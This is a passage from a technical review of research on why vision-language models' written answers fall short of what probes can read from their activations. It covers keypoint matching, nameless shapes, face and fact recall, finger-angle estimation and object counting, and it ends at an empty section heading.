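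Text placed before the image can change the visual features themselves. Liu and colleagues found that naming the object first raised their score for matching points only slightly, from 46.1% to 46.5%, while naming the wrong object lowered it to 44.9%. The effect was larger for dividing difficult road scenes into labelled regions, where telling the model that it was looking at a highway at night raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2.

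### Retraining one part at a time

The remaining possibility is that the language model receives good features but fails to use them. The LoRA comparison mentioned earlier tests this. Fu and colleagues tuned each part of the model separately, with 16.7 million trainable parameters and 5,000 examples per task each time. On most tasks, tuning the language model helped most.

Tuning the language model also did the most to correct the preference for certain letters. On low-level matching, it reduced the distance between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.49 to 0.12. The distance was 0.36 after tuning the projector and 0.50 after tuning the encoder. The tuned language model paid more attention to the reference point and the four options, especially in its fourth layer. Tuning the projector or the encoder had no such consistent effect.

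This supports the view that the language model was the limiting part, but it also strengthens the earlier objection that the VLM has to find the dots and the cosine readout doesn't. If tuning taught the language model to locate the dots, some of the original gap came from failing to locate them rather than failing to compare them.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the art and 3D tasks have no dots. With DINOv2, the gap on the 3D task was still 28 points. Tuning the language model helped less on that task, so the evidence that the language model causes the gap is weaker there. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement partly to differences between the training and test pictures and partly to the task requiring more abstract features. The experiments also leave open why VLMs don't learn during training to use features that can be read with a simple comparison.

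### Recognition, counting and spatial relations

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, asked simpler questions, such as which breed a dog is or how many dogs are in the picture. They trained linear probes at three points in each model: on the encoder's output, the projector's output and the language model's output. In each case they averaged the vectors first. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were, in per cent:

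| Question | Guessing | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Output probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | 7 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breed | 7 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 7 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Number of objects, 1 to 4 | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

In one control, the probes did little better than guessing when the labels were randomly shuffled, so they weren't simply memorising the training data. The other control tested Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, without any pictures. It scored 11.6% on dog breeds and 25.6% on spatial relations, so the text alone was little help in answering.

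For dog breeds, the breed information is lost inside the language model. The breed was easy to read from the projector's output, but a probe on the language model's output did almost as badly as the written answer. InstructBLIP, another VLM, failed at a later point on ordinary objects. A probe on its output was right 95.0% of the time, while its written answers were right only 70.0% of the time, so the class was often still decodable when the model failed to name it.

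The breed probe learned from 1,500 labelled pictures and the VLM from none of them, but this difference can explain only a small part of LLaVA's deficit. CLIP, which has the same kind of image encoder as LLaVA-1.5, classified 84.0% of the dogs correctly when given only the names of the 15 breeds. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the deficit comes from the fine-tuning data, in which only 0.17% of the examples concern dog breeds. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.4% when its language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, but it remained well below the encoder probe's, which stayed at about 91%.

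Spatial relations showed the opposite pattern, with the model's answers more accurate than the encoder probe. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of these questions correctly, while the probe on its encoder reached 50.5%. The language model gets the picture only through the encoder, and Vicuna without the picture did no better than guessing, so the encoder's patch vectors must have contained spatial information that the probe missed. This contradicts Chandhok and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder loses the arrangement of the objects.

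Two features of the probe's design may explain this result. Averaging all the patches discards much of the layout, as it did with the truck's blinkers. The probe also had no access to the question. Whether "left" is correct depends on whether the question asks about the dog relative to the cat or the cat relative to the dog, so the probe may have had to guess the direction. If it could tell side-by-side pairs from stacked ones but guessed the direction within each pair, it would score 50%. The encoder probes in all the models scored between 47% and 51%.

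A VLM's language model can also do some of the visual processing. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports experiments that disabled parts of self-attention in three CLIP-based VLMs. When this left the visual features with less information about their surroundings, the language model could largely compensate. The whole VLM may therefore do better than a poor probe score at the encoder suggests.

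*Sophon* (2026) also reports that probes at the position where the answer begins could tell left from right in all four open VLMs it tested, although the models' own answers were at chance.

Some spatial features do seem to be weak in the activations. *SpatialProbe* (2026) compared 18 VLMs and found that their activations separated positions best, orientations less well and geometry worst. Linear probes read geometry only slightly above chance, and small nonlinear networks did no better. But probes can read at least one geometric property well. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a linear probe on the averaged visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-3B explained 83% of the variation in the physical slant of textured surfaces, which the model judged badly when prompted.

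### Tuning the middle layers on documents

Retraining can also help locate the problem within the language model. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, asked yes-or-no questions about simple coloured shapes, printed words, page layouts and charts, such as "Is the red boxed region a title?" They trained linear probes on every layer of the language model and compared the best layer's probe with the model's written answers.

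The best position to read was usually the last token of the input, and the best layer was often an intermediate one. Reading the average of the visual tokens mostly gave accuracy near 50%, the level of guessing. This is unsurprising, since the image came before the question and its tokens couldn't yet contain the answer.

They then fine-tuned either all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's language model or only some of them, keeping the encoder and projector frozen. The middle layers in the table are the 31 layers from 13 to 43. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

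| Subject | Best probe | Answer | Gap | Answer, all layers tuned | Gap | Answer, middle layers tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 92.8 | 68.0 | 24.8 | 92.3 | 4.3 | 93.2 | 3.2 |
| Words | 79.8 | 54.4 | 25.4 | 68.1 | 16.3 | 70.0 | 14.4 |
| Page layout | 92.9 | 66.5 | 26.4 | 83.4 | 9.5 | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| Charts | 70.5 | 63.3 | 7.1 | 66.5 | 5.6 | 66.4 | 5.7 |

The initial gaps are probably inflated because Kawasaki and colleagues kept only questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered wrongly. This removed 78% of the samples, and a larger model from the same family is likely to repeat some of those errors. The probes had also learned from about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task. The gaps after fine-tuning are a fairer measure because the answering model had then learned from task labels too. These gaps range from about 4 to 16 points when all layers are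 tuned, and the largest is for reading words.

Tuning only the middle layers gave more accurate answers than tuning all layers on just two of the four tasks, and the differences were small, although Kawasaki and colleagues write that tuning intermediate layers consistently works better. Some schedules that combined the middle layers with the lower ones did better. For example, tuning the lower layers first and then the middle ones raised accuracy on page layout to 88.3%. But the best schedule varied by task, and choosing the best of nine by test score biases the result in its favour.

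The contrast with the upper layers is clearer. Tuning the middle layers raised accuracy by 3 to 25 points, while tuning only the last 20 layers, those closest to the output, changed it by at most 1.2 points on any task. The middle layers make up a larger share of the network, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The encoder and projector features were the same throughout, so these gains, like those from tuning the language model on point matching, came from the language model making better use of the features it already received.

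Tuning helped much less on ordinary document questions with open-ended answers. The model's DocVQA score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely its text matches the correct answer, rose from 0.938 to 0.947 after tuning all layers and to 0.949 after tuning the middle and upper ones.

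## Recognising objects that have no name

The matching experiments did not explain why VLMs fail to use image features that a simple comparison can pick up. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the models compare things mainly through words. A VLM can match the pedals of two bicycles by labelling both "pedal". The joint between a bicycle's top tube and head tube has no everyday name, so the model has to use a rough description, which may also fit the wrong point. If this is right, VLMs should do worse on nameless things even when their activations distinguish those things well.

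### Pedals and tube joints

Shahgir and colleagues tested this on semantic correspondence, again with four lettered points to choose from. They used photographs from SPair-71k, in which annotators marked the same keypoints on every object of a category. The researchers sorted these keypoints by hand into named ones, such as pedals, seats and handlebars, and unnamed ones, such as the junction of the handlebars and the stem. This gave 11,362 questions with a named reference point and 11,792 with an unnamed one.

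They compared three ways of getting an answer. For a direct answer, they began the model's reply with "The correct answer is (", so that only the letter was missing. For a step-by-step answer, they told the model to think before choosing, and a second language model extracted the letter from its text. The third way was a training-free readout from the language model's activations. It takes the visual tokens in a square of 30 by 30 pixels around each point and compares two squares by

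$$\text{MaxSim}(A, B) = \sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(a, b),$$

where $A$ holds the tokens of the reference square and $B$ those of a lettered one. For each token in $A$, the formula takes the most similar token in $B$, which avoids averaging the tokens first. The lettered point with the highest total is the answer. Shahgir and colleagues ran this readout at every layer and reported the best one. Some of the results were, in per cent:

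| Model | Keypoints | Direct | Step by step | Readout | Readout's lead over the better text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | named | 36.6 | 57.4 | 68.7 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | unnamed | 32.4 | 42.2 | 60.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | named | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | unnamed | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | named | 34.3 | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | unnamed | 28.2 | 34.4 | 51.1 | 16.7 |

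Choosing the best layer by its test score and giving the readout the coordinates both favour the readout. But these advantages apply to both named and unnamed points, so they are unlikely to explain why the readout's lead for Qwen3-VL-8B grows from 3.3 to 13.7 points.

Part of the problem is visual, however, because the 8B model's readout was also 7 points less accurate on unnamed points. Its better text answer was 17.4 points less accurate, which leaves about 10 points that harder features don't explain. In two of the weakest models, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B (one of Google's open models), the readout's lead was instead larger on named points. But their direct answers were close to guessing on both kinds, so these results are weak evidence about the role of names.

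### Invented shapes and unfamiliar faces

Keypoints in photographs also differ in size, sharpness and visibility, so Shahgir and colleagues drew pictures in which they could control these factors. The named objects were ten common shapes, such as stars and circles. The nameless ones were tangled squiggles, which a program made by drawing a smooth curve through randomly placed anchor points. The model saw a reference shape in one picture and had to find it among four lettered shapes in a second.

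| Model | Shapes | Direct | Step by step | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | common | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | invented | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | common | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | invented | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | common | 55.1 | 90.9 | 89.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | invented | 32.6 | 31.4 | 90.4 |

On invented shapes, Qwen3-VL-2B's direct answers were right 29.0% of the time, little better than guessing, while the readout from its best layer was right 74.2% of the time. InternVL3.5-14B gives the clearest comparison because its readout was about equally accurate on named and invented shapes. The accuracy of its better text answer still fell from 90.9% on named shapes to 32.6% on invented ones. This drop can't be simply because the invented shapes were harder to tell apart from the activations.

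The results for faces are more ambiguous. The researchers compared celebrities with AI-generated strangers, all East Asian men, so that the models couldn't rely on sex or ethnicity. An image generator made four new pictures of each person. A celebrity counted as known if the model could name him in at least one of the four, which left only 8 to 11 known celebrities per model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the better text answer fell from 85.2% on celebrities to 65.7% on strangers, and the readout fell almost as much, from 92.8% to 74.1%. The readout's lead was nearly the same for both groups, at 7.6 points on celebrities and 8.4 on strangers. Both scores may have fallen because the model has better features for faces that appear often in its training data. With the 2B model, the lead grew from 20.1 points on celebrities to 29.7 on strangers.

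### When thinking step by step helps

Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy by 20.8 points on named keypoints, 9.8 on unnamed ones and 43.2 on common shapes. Writing out labels lets the model compare words instead of visual features. In one example, it wrote that the reference point was on an aircraft's nose cone, labelled each of the four options, and chose the one with the same label.

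When an object has no name, the model's written label for it can be misleading. In a question about two cars, the model described both B and D as the top of the rear window and picked B, which was at the bottom. On invented shapes, reasoning before answering lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 37.7%. Its direct answers must have used some visual information that its descriptions left out or distorted.

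Names don't guarantee a benefit, though. On celebrities, step-by-step reasoning lowered the 2B model's accuracy from 77.1% to 59.2%.

Prompting can match art styles more accurately than a readout when the model can identify the artist. Shahgir and colleagues asked which of four paintings matched the style of a reference, and treated paintings by the same artist as having the same style. For artists it could identify, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0% with step-by-step answers, against 68.2% for the better of two readouts. For other artists, step-by-step answers scored 37.2% and the better readout 51.8%. Because the task defines style by artist, identifying the artist is enough to find the match.

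### How names appear layer by layer

The logit lens, which turns activations into words, shows at which layers the names emerge. Shahgir and colleagues followed one visual token from a picture of a star through the 48 layers of Gemma 3 12B. Up to about layer 30, the top word was unrelated, such as "and" or "in". Around layers 31 to 33 it was a rough description, such as "triangle" or "pointed", and at about layer 34 it became "star". In the deepest layers it was "five", presumably for the star's five points. A token from a photograph of the singer Jungkook likewise produced his name and then the name of his group, BTS. A token from a squiggle produced "legs".

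To go beyond single examples, the researchers collected the top words for all the visual tokens of each shape. They then measured how much the sets of words $A$ and $B$ for two shapes in the same picture differed, using the Jaccard distance:

$$D_J(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The sets {star, five} and {circle, round} have no word in common, so their distance is 1. The sets {legs, line} and {legs, black} share one of their three distinct words, so their distance is 2/3. In both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the average distance from layer 4 onwards was higher for common shapes than for squiggles and higher for celebrities than for strangers. Since the words in Gemma's first 30 layers mean little, only its later layers are good evidence about naming.

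### Teaching names and teaching the task

If missing names cause the failures, supplying names should help. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned two models to name ten squiggles. The training pictures each contained at most two shapes, with questions such as "What is this shape called?", so the models never practised matching shapes between pictures. Afterwards, their direct answers on the matching task had these accuracies, in per cent:

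| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| People's names, such as "Mary" | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary objects, such as "brick" | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Even names that were meaningless strings more than doubled the accuracy of both models. When Qwen3-VL-2B reasoned step by step after learning the object names, it described the reference and option D as bricks and so chose D. The words from the logit lens also became more distinct, and for Qwen the three sets of names ranked in the same order by distinctness as by accuracy.

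The names may not account for all of the improvement. The readout also became more accurate, so training had changed the visual information in the activations. In some training questions, the model had to pick which of two shapes in a picture was, for example, the arrow, which rewards telling shapes apart. Training the models to distinguish the same squiggles without naming them would have been a useful control.

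A model can also learn a name from the prompt, without training. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed five VLMs an object with an invented name among other captioned pictures, then asked them to caption an altered version of it. The models used the new name most for wholly invented objects, less for hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and least for familiar things such as chairs. When rating whether the name still fitted an altered object, they accepted changes that people rejected, which suggests that a model can learn a name without learning when it stops applying.

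A model can also learn to match objects without learning names for them. Shahgir and colleagues trained the same two models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of squiggle pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity, and from 28.6% to 90.5% on mazes with a 5-by-5 grid, which look nothing like squiggles. Accuracy was lower on more complex shapes, such as squiggles with 100 anchor points instead of 30, where it was 61.4%. The model had no names for these new shapes, and its logit-lens words were less distinct than after it had learned the object names. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that it had learned to compare visual details directly.

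One of their results fits this conclusion poorly. The same training raised the 2B model's direct accuracy from 36.6% to 52.3% on named keypoints, but only from 32.4% to 38.1% on unnamed ones. If the model had mainly learned to compare details without words, accuracy on unnamed keypoints should have risen at least as much. Some of the gain may come from learning the format, such as how to find the reference mark and the letters. But format can't explain all of it, because the model's own descriptions of the differences between two scenes also improved slightly, from an average of 4.5 to 5.1 out of 10 as rated by another model.

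Shahgir and colleagues tested only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and frontier models do much better on at least one kind of novelty. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) generated pictures of animals with unfamiliar combinations of shape, texture and pattern. A model sees one picture that shows an invented concept and a few that don't, and has to work out which feature defines the concept and then classify new pictures. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.90 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.89, compared with 0.56 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.52 for InternVL3.5-8B. A similarity rule applied to frozen encoders scored about 0.61. The prompt told the VLMs to look for a shape, texture or pattern, and many of these features have names, so the test doesn't show whether frontier models can compare nameless details. But the results make it risky to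 assume that frontier models share the small models' failures.

### Facts that are easier to reach by name

Relying on names also affects what a VLM can recall about things it does recognise. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, with factual questions about each. The researchers first asked each VLM to name the subject of each picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly. They then asked every question in two forms, one with the name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and one that referred only to the picture.

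LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45.3% when it was given a name to 27.6% when it was given a picture instead, a drop of 17.7 points. The drop was 12.1 points for a LLaVA model with 34 billion parameters and 4.3 points for Qwen2-VL. When asked for the spouse or parent of the person in a picture, the models often named the person in the picture instead.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that the models identify the subject too late, leaving too few layers to look up the fact. To find out when identification happens, they replaced the activations at the visual tokens with those from a picture of something else. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model named the substitute every time when the replacement was made at any layer up to 14, and mostly named the original when it was made from about layer 20 onward. The decisive information about identity therefore reaches the text between these layers. But having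 more layers left didn't seem to help. In a related model, the drop was 18.2 points for subjects whose identity was already available in the visual tokens before layer 5, and 15.4 points for the rest.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that could fit both findings. When a question names its subject, a language model retrieves facts about that subject in the feed-forward networks of its early layers. If the subject is pictured instead and its identity reaches the question's tokens only after those layers, it arrives too late for this retrieval, even if the visual tokens encoded it earlier. Linear probes on the question's tokens supported this explanation. In three LLaVA models, the probes identified the pictured object well only from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which recall facts almost as well from pictures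 as from names, the probes did well at every layer.

Venhoff and colleagues then took early feed-forward outputs from the original language models, which had read the name, and copied them into the LLaVA models. This corrected the answers to 35% of a sample of questions that only the original language models had answered correctly. Copying the outputs to random positions corrected 16%, so missing the early layers explains only part of the problem.

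A simpler remedy is to have the model write down what it recognises before it answers. Step-by-step prompts raised the accuracy of Pixtral-Large, a VLM with 124 billion parameters, from 56% to 71%, just below its language model's 72%. They didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 19% to 18%.

### Predicting which answers will fail

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found an even larger difference in accuracy between questions that name an object and questions that only show it. Seven VLMs averaged 84.7% when the question named the object and 42.05% when they had to rely on the picture. When asked to add or multiply with a digit, they were right 99% of the time if the digit was in the text and 31% if it was handwritten in the picture. The researchers kept only questions that each model could answer when given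 both the name and the picture, so the high scores with names partly reflect this selection. PopVQA has no such filter, which helps explain its smaller drops.

Ashok and colleagues then trained linear probes on activations from layer 20 of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model to predict whether its answer from a picture would be wrong. The probes' accuracy ranged from 92.6% on landmarks to 99.3% on digits, compared with 53% and 81% for always predicting the more common outcome. The headline figure of over 92% applies only to these filtered questions. On OKVQA, a set of more ordinary questions about pictures, the probe reached 64.3%, compared with 51.3% for always predicting the more common outcome.

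They also combined the probe with the model's own confidence to decide which questions the model should answer. This raised the share of questions it answered by about 3.8 percentage points on average, at a similar error rate. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 7.87 percentage points, but 7.87% is the average relative increase.

These probes predict whether a model will fail, not which fact it is missing, so their success doesn't show that the right answer was decodable. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) tested whether probes can also identify the reason for a failure. In 14.4% to 21.0% of cases on PopVQA, four newer VLMs recognised the subject but answered correctly only when the question named it. In about 37% of cases, they failed even with the name. Probes predicted fairly well whether a model that recognised the subject would answer correctly, with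 an average score of 62.7 against 29.6 for random guessing. They barely distinguished failures that a name would fix from failures where the model lacked the fact, scoring 53.5 against 49.8.

For VLMs that reason at length before answering, the main obstacle can be finding the name. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, including Qwen3.8-27B, on questions about pictured subjects. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had misidentified the subject, and replacing the picture with the subject's name fixed 84.9% of these.

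Min and colleagues also took reasoning that had ended in a wrong name and inserted text just before the first wrong guess. A general description of the picture raised accuracy by 2.1 points. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised it by 13.3 points. The researchers kept only clues from which another model could work out the name without the picture, which gave the clues an advantage.

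## Hand angles and object counts that the text answer gets wrong

When a VLM is shown seven circles and answers "five", a missing name can't explain the error, because the model has a word for seven. With numbers, we can also measure how wrong an answer is. In 2026, researchers compared text answers with probes on two quantities: how far a finger is bent and how many objects a picture contains.

### Predicting finger angles with a small probe

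*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (Shkolnikov, 2026) used 8,000 photographs from FreiHAND, a dataset that records the 3D positions of 21 points on each hand. These positions give the bend of each finger, averaged over its three joints, so each photograph has five target angles. The paper trained probes to predict these angles on 6,400 photographs and tested them on the other 1,600.

Each probe reads $\bar h$, the average of the activations at one layer, using reduced-rank ridge regression. The ridge step finds the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ that minimise

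$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - W\bar h_i - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ holds the five true angles. The second term keeps the weights small, so that the probe doesn't fit noise. A singular value decomposition then splits $W$ into a sum of simple patterns, and the probe keeps the $r$ strongest:

$$W \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j u_j v_j^\top.$$

With $r = 3$, the probe extracts three numbers from the activations and computes all five angles from them. This can work because fingers tend to bend together. Shkolnikov tried ranks from 3 to 8 and recommends 5. But the probe's weight matrix has only five rows, one per angle, so its rank can't exceed 5 anyway, and the recommended setting is just plain ridge regression. Shkolnikov puts the probe at about 6,000 parameters, on top of an encoder with about 300 million.

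| Method | Model | Labelled pictures | Mean error (degrees) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 | 39.3 | – |
| Step-by-step answer | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 | 139.3 | – |
| Prompt with examples | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 | 20.0 | – |
| LoRA, answer in text | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,000 | 7.45 | 0.299 |
| Probe | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 6,400 | 7.28 | 0.435 |
| LoRA, answer in text | Gemma 3 4B | 2,000 | 6.51 | 0.400 |
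| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | 6,400 | 6.59 | 0.505 |
| Probe | SigLIP 2 | 6,400 | 6.14 | 0.559 |

The paper's headline result is that the best prompt's error, 20.0 degrees, is 3.3 times the best probe's, 6.14 degrees. Its discussion mistakenly attributes both figures to the same model. The probe read SigLIP 2, an image encoder, while the text came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Within Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the probe's error is 7.28 degrees, so the gap is 2.7-fold.

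Even the smaller gap is weaker evidence about vision than it seems. The true angles have a standard deviation of 4.9 degrees for the thumb and 13 to 16 degrees for the other fingers. If they roughly follow a bell curve, always answering with the average angle would give a mean error of about 10 degrees. Averaging the three examples in the prompt would give an error of about 12. An error of 20 degrees is therefore worse than the model could have achieved without the picture, which suggests that it often got the scale wrong, for example by misjudging what counts as zero or what range is plausible. Step-by-step answers often gave angles that a finger can't reach.

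MediaPipe Hands, a program built to track hands, also did worse than a constant guess, with a mean error of 16.3 degrees. Shkolnikov attributes this to the difficulty of judging depth from one camera, but differences in how the two systems define the angles may contribute. Shkolnikov doesn't report the correlation between the text answers and the true angles, which would help to show whether the answers are on the wrong scale or don't use the picture.

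The probe is moderately accurate, with a mean error about 40% lower than that of a constant guess. It did well on the middle and ring fingers, with an $R^2$ of about 0.7 for SigLIP 2, and poorly on the thumb, at 0.195. Shkolnikov chose the layer and settings on the test pictures, but repeating the choice with proper cross-validation hardly changed the scores of the models in the table. Probes trained on shuffled labels or raw pixels failed completely.

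As with the truck's blinkers, averaging the activations hid some of the information. On pictures of heads, a ridge probe on DINOv2 could barely predict how far the head was tilted sideways, with an $R^2$ of 0.05, while an attention probe reached 0.78. The 0.78 is somewhat optimistic because Shkolnikov used the test set to decide when to stop training, but this can't explain most of the difference.

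### What LoRA recovers

After LoRA training on 2,000 pictures, both VLMs could write down the angles about as accurately as their probes could predict them. Their mean errors differed from those of the probes by less than 0.2 degrees, but their $R^2$ was clearly lower. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true angles that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

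$R^2$ uses squared errors, so a few large errors can lower it a lot. Suppose one method is off by 6 degrees on each of ten pictures, while another is off by 4 degrees on nine and by 24 on the tenth. Both have a mean absolute error of 6 degrees, but the second has twice the mean squared error. If the angles have a standard deviation of 15 degrees, $R^2$ is 0.84 for the first method and 0.68 for the second.

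The LoRA models behaved like the second method. Gemma's text answer was off by more than 20 degrees in 6.4% of cases and Qwen's in 9.1%. This is partly because of how the methods are trained. Ridge regression minimises squared errors, so it avoids large misses and leans towards the average when the picture is unclear. *RELISH* (2026) points out that training on text penalises wrong tokens instead of numerical distance. If the true angle is 31.5 and the model writes one digit at a time, "32.5" and "91.5" each contain one wrong digit, although the second is 60 degrees off.

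After LoRA training, the models gave the angles in text almost as accurately as the probe did, so having to answer in words isn't the main obstacle. The training also taught the models which scale to use, which may account for much of the improvement over prompting.

LoRA also changed the activations, so only the probe on the frozen model gives evidence about that model. In the original Gemma, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.505 at the first layer of the language model to 0.181 at the last. After LoRA, it fell from 0.530 to 0.283. Still, LoRA needed fewer than a third as many pictures to reach a similar error, so it probably mostly taught the model to use features it already had.

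The tuned Gemma's text answers had a higher $R^2$ (0.400) than the probe on its last layer (0.283). The text answers can draw on earlier layers through attention, whereas the probe used only the average activations from one layer. A drop in a probe's score in later layers therefore doesn't prove that the model can no longer use the information.

In *Anchored, Not Graded*, the VLMs' text answers about the slant of textured surfaces kept returning to a few values. Linear readouts of the visual tokens in three VLMs were off by 10 to 15 degrees on average, and they gave between 333 and 354 different predictions for 400 pictures. The text answers were therefore much coarser than the information that reached the language model.

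### Three probes for one count

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) tested counting with drawings of one to nine circles, squares and triangles on a white background. Its four datasets of 1,170 pictures differ in whether the colours and the shapes vary within a picture. The two InternVL2 models tested, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, answered 24% to 43% of questions correctly. Two Qwen3-VL models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, answered 61% to 92% correctly.

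At each layer of the language model, the researchers trained probes on the activation at the last token of the question to predict the true count, the count the model would output, and whether the model would be wrong. If a picture contains seven objects and the model outputs five, the probes should predict "seven", "five" and "error". The design comes from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025), which decoded both the correct sum and the model's own answer while language models added three-digit numbers.

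The form of the probe made a large difference. A probe that computes a single number and rounds it did badly, especially in later layers. It can succeed only if the counts lie in order along one line in the activations. Logistic regression, which learns a separate direction for each count, did much better. So did a small nonlinear network and a circular probe, which places the counts around a clock face and reads the angle:

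$$\hat y = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\text{atan2}(w_1^\top h,\; w_2^\top h).$$

Averaged over the models and drawings, these three kinds of probe recovered the true count with F1 scores above 80%, and the scores were close to perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. F1 combines how many cases of a class a classifier finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The probes for the true count scored best at earlier layers than the probes for the stated count, which peaked near the last layer. The logistic probe, which is linear, did about as well as the neural network probe, so the good scores didn't depend on a powerful probe.

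The scores for predicting errors on the InternVL2 models were nearly perfect, but they need careful interpretation because these models are usually wrong. If a model errs on a fraction $p$ of the pictures, a detector that always predicts an error has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ on the error class. For InternVL2-1B, that F1 is about 85%.

A detector can also predict errors just by measuring how crowded a picture is, since crowded pictures cause more errors. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect that the error probes they trained on the vision encoders did this. The probes on the language model could do the same, since they can decode the count well.

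### Comparing the directions of the probes

A layer could contain both the true count and the stated count but encode them along different directions. El-Shangiti and colleagues tested this by comparing the weights of the two probes. Each weight matrix $W$ has one row per count. A singular value decomposition gives the $k$ main directions that each probe reads, which form the columns of $U_{\text{true}}$ and $U_{\text{stated}}$. The similarity score is

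$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i, \qquad \rho_1,\dots,\rho_k = \text{singular values of } U_{\text{true}}^\top U_{\text{stated}}.$$

$S$ is 1 when the two probes read the same set of directions, and 0 when every direction in one probe is at right angles to every direction in the other. When each probe has only one direction, $S$ is the absolute cosine similarity of the two directions.

The scores were close to 0 for the circular probe and the nonlinear network, and higher but still limited for the linear probes. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the true count is only weakly connected to the directions that produce the answer.

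But two probes trained on the same labels from different random starting points might also get a low score, because an activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and many different directions may predict the same count equally well. The comparison needs that score as a baseline, which El-Shangiti and colleagues don't report. Qwen3-VL-8B could serve as a check. It answered more than 90% of the questions correctly on two of the datasets, so the true and stated counts were almost the same labels there, and a low score would mostly reflect how the probes were trained.

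### Steering towards the right answer

To test whether the probe's directions affect the answer, the researchers changed the activation $h$ while InternVL2-1B was running. If $w_y$ is the logistic probe's weight vector for the true count $y$, and $w_{\hat y}$ the one for the count that the model first gave, then

$$v = \frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha \, \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{d}} \, v,$$

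where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For a picture of seven objects that the model counted as five, this pushes the activation away from "five" and towards "seven". They tried strengths from 5 to 65. These can be large changes. With 900 dimensions, for example, $\alpha = 30$ adds a vector as long as the activation itself.

Steering along the probe's directions raised accuracy from about 27% to 46% on drawings with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two of the other datasets. Very strong steering along these directions lowered accuracy. Random directions of the same length didn't help, and usually lowered accuracy as $\alpha$ grew.

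The formula contains the true count, so nobody could use it to correct a model on new pictures. The comparison with random directions shows that these directions can influence the answer, but not that the model normally relies on them. A useful further test would steer towards a wrong count, such as "three" in the same picture. If the model answered "three" just as readily, the directions could set the answer whatever the picture contains.

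### Asking again when a probe predicts an error

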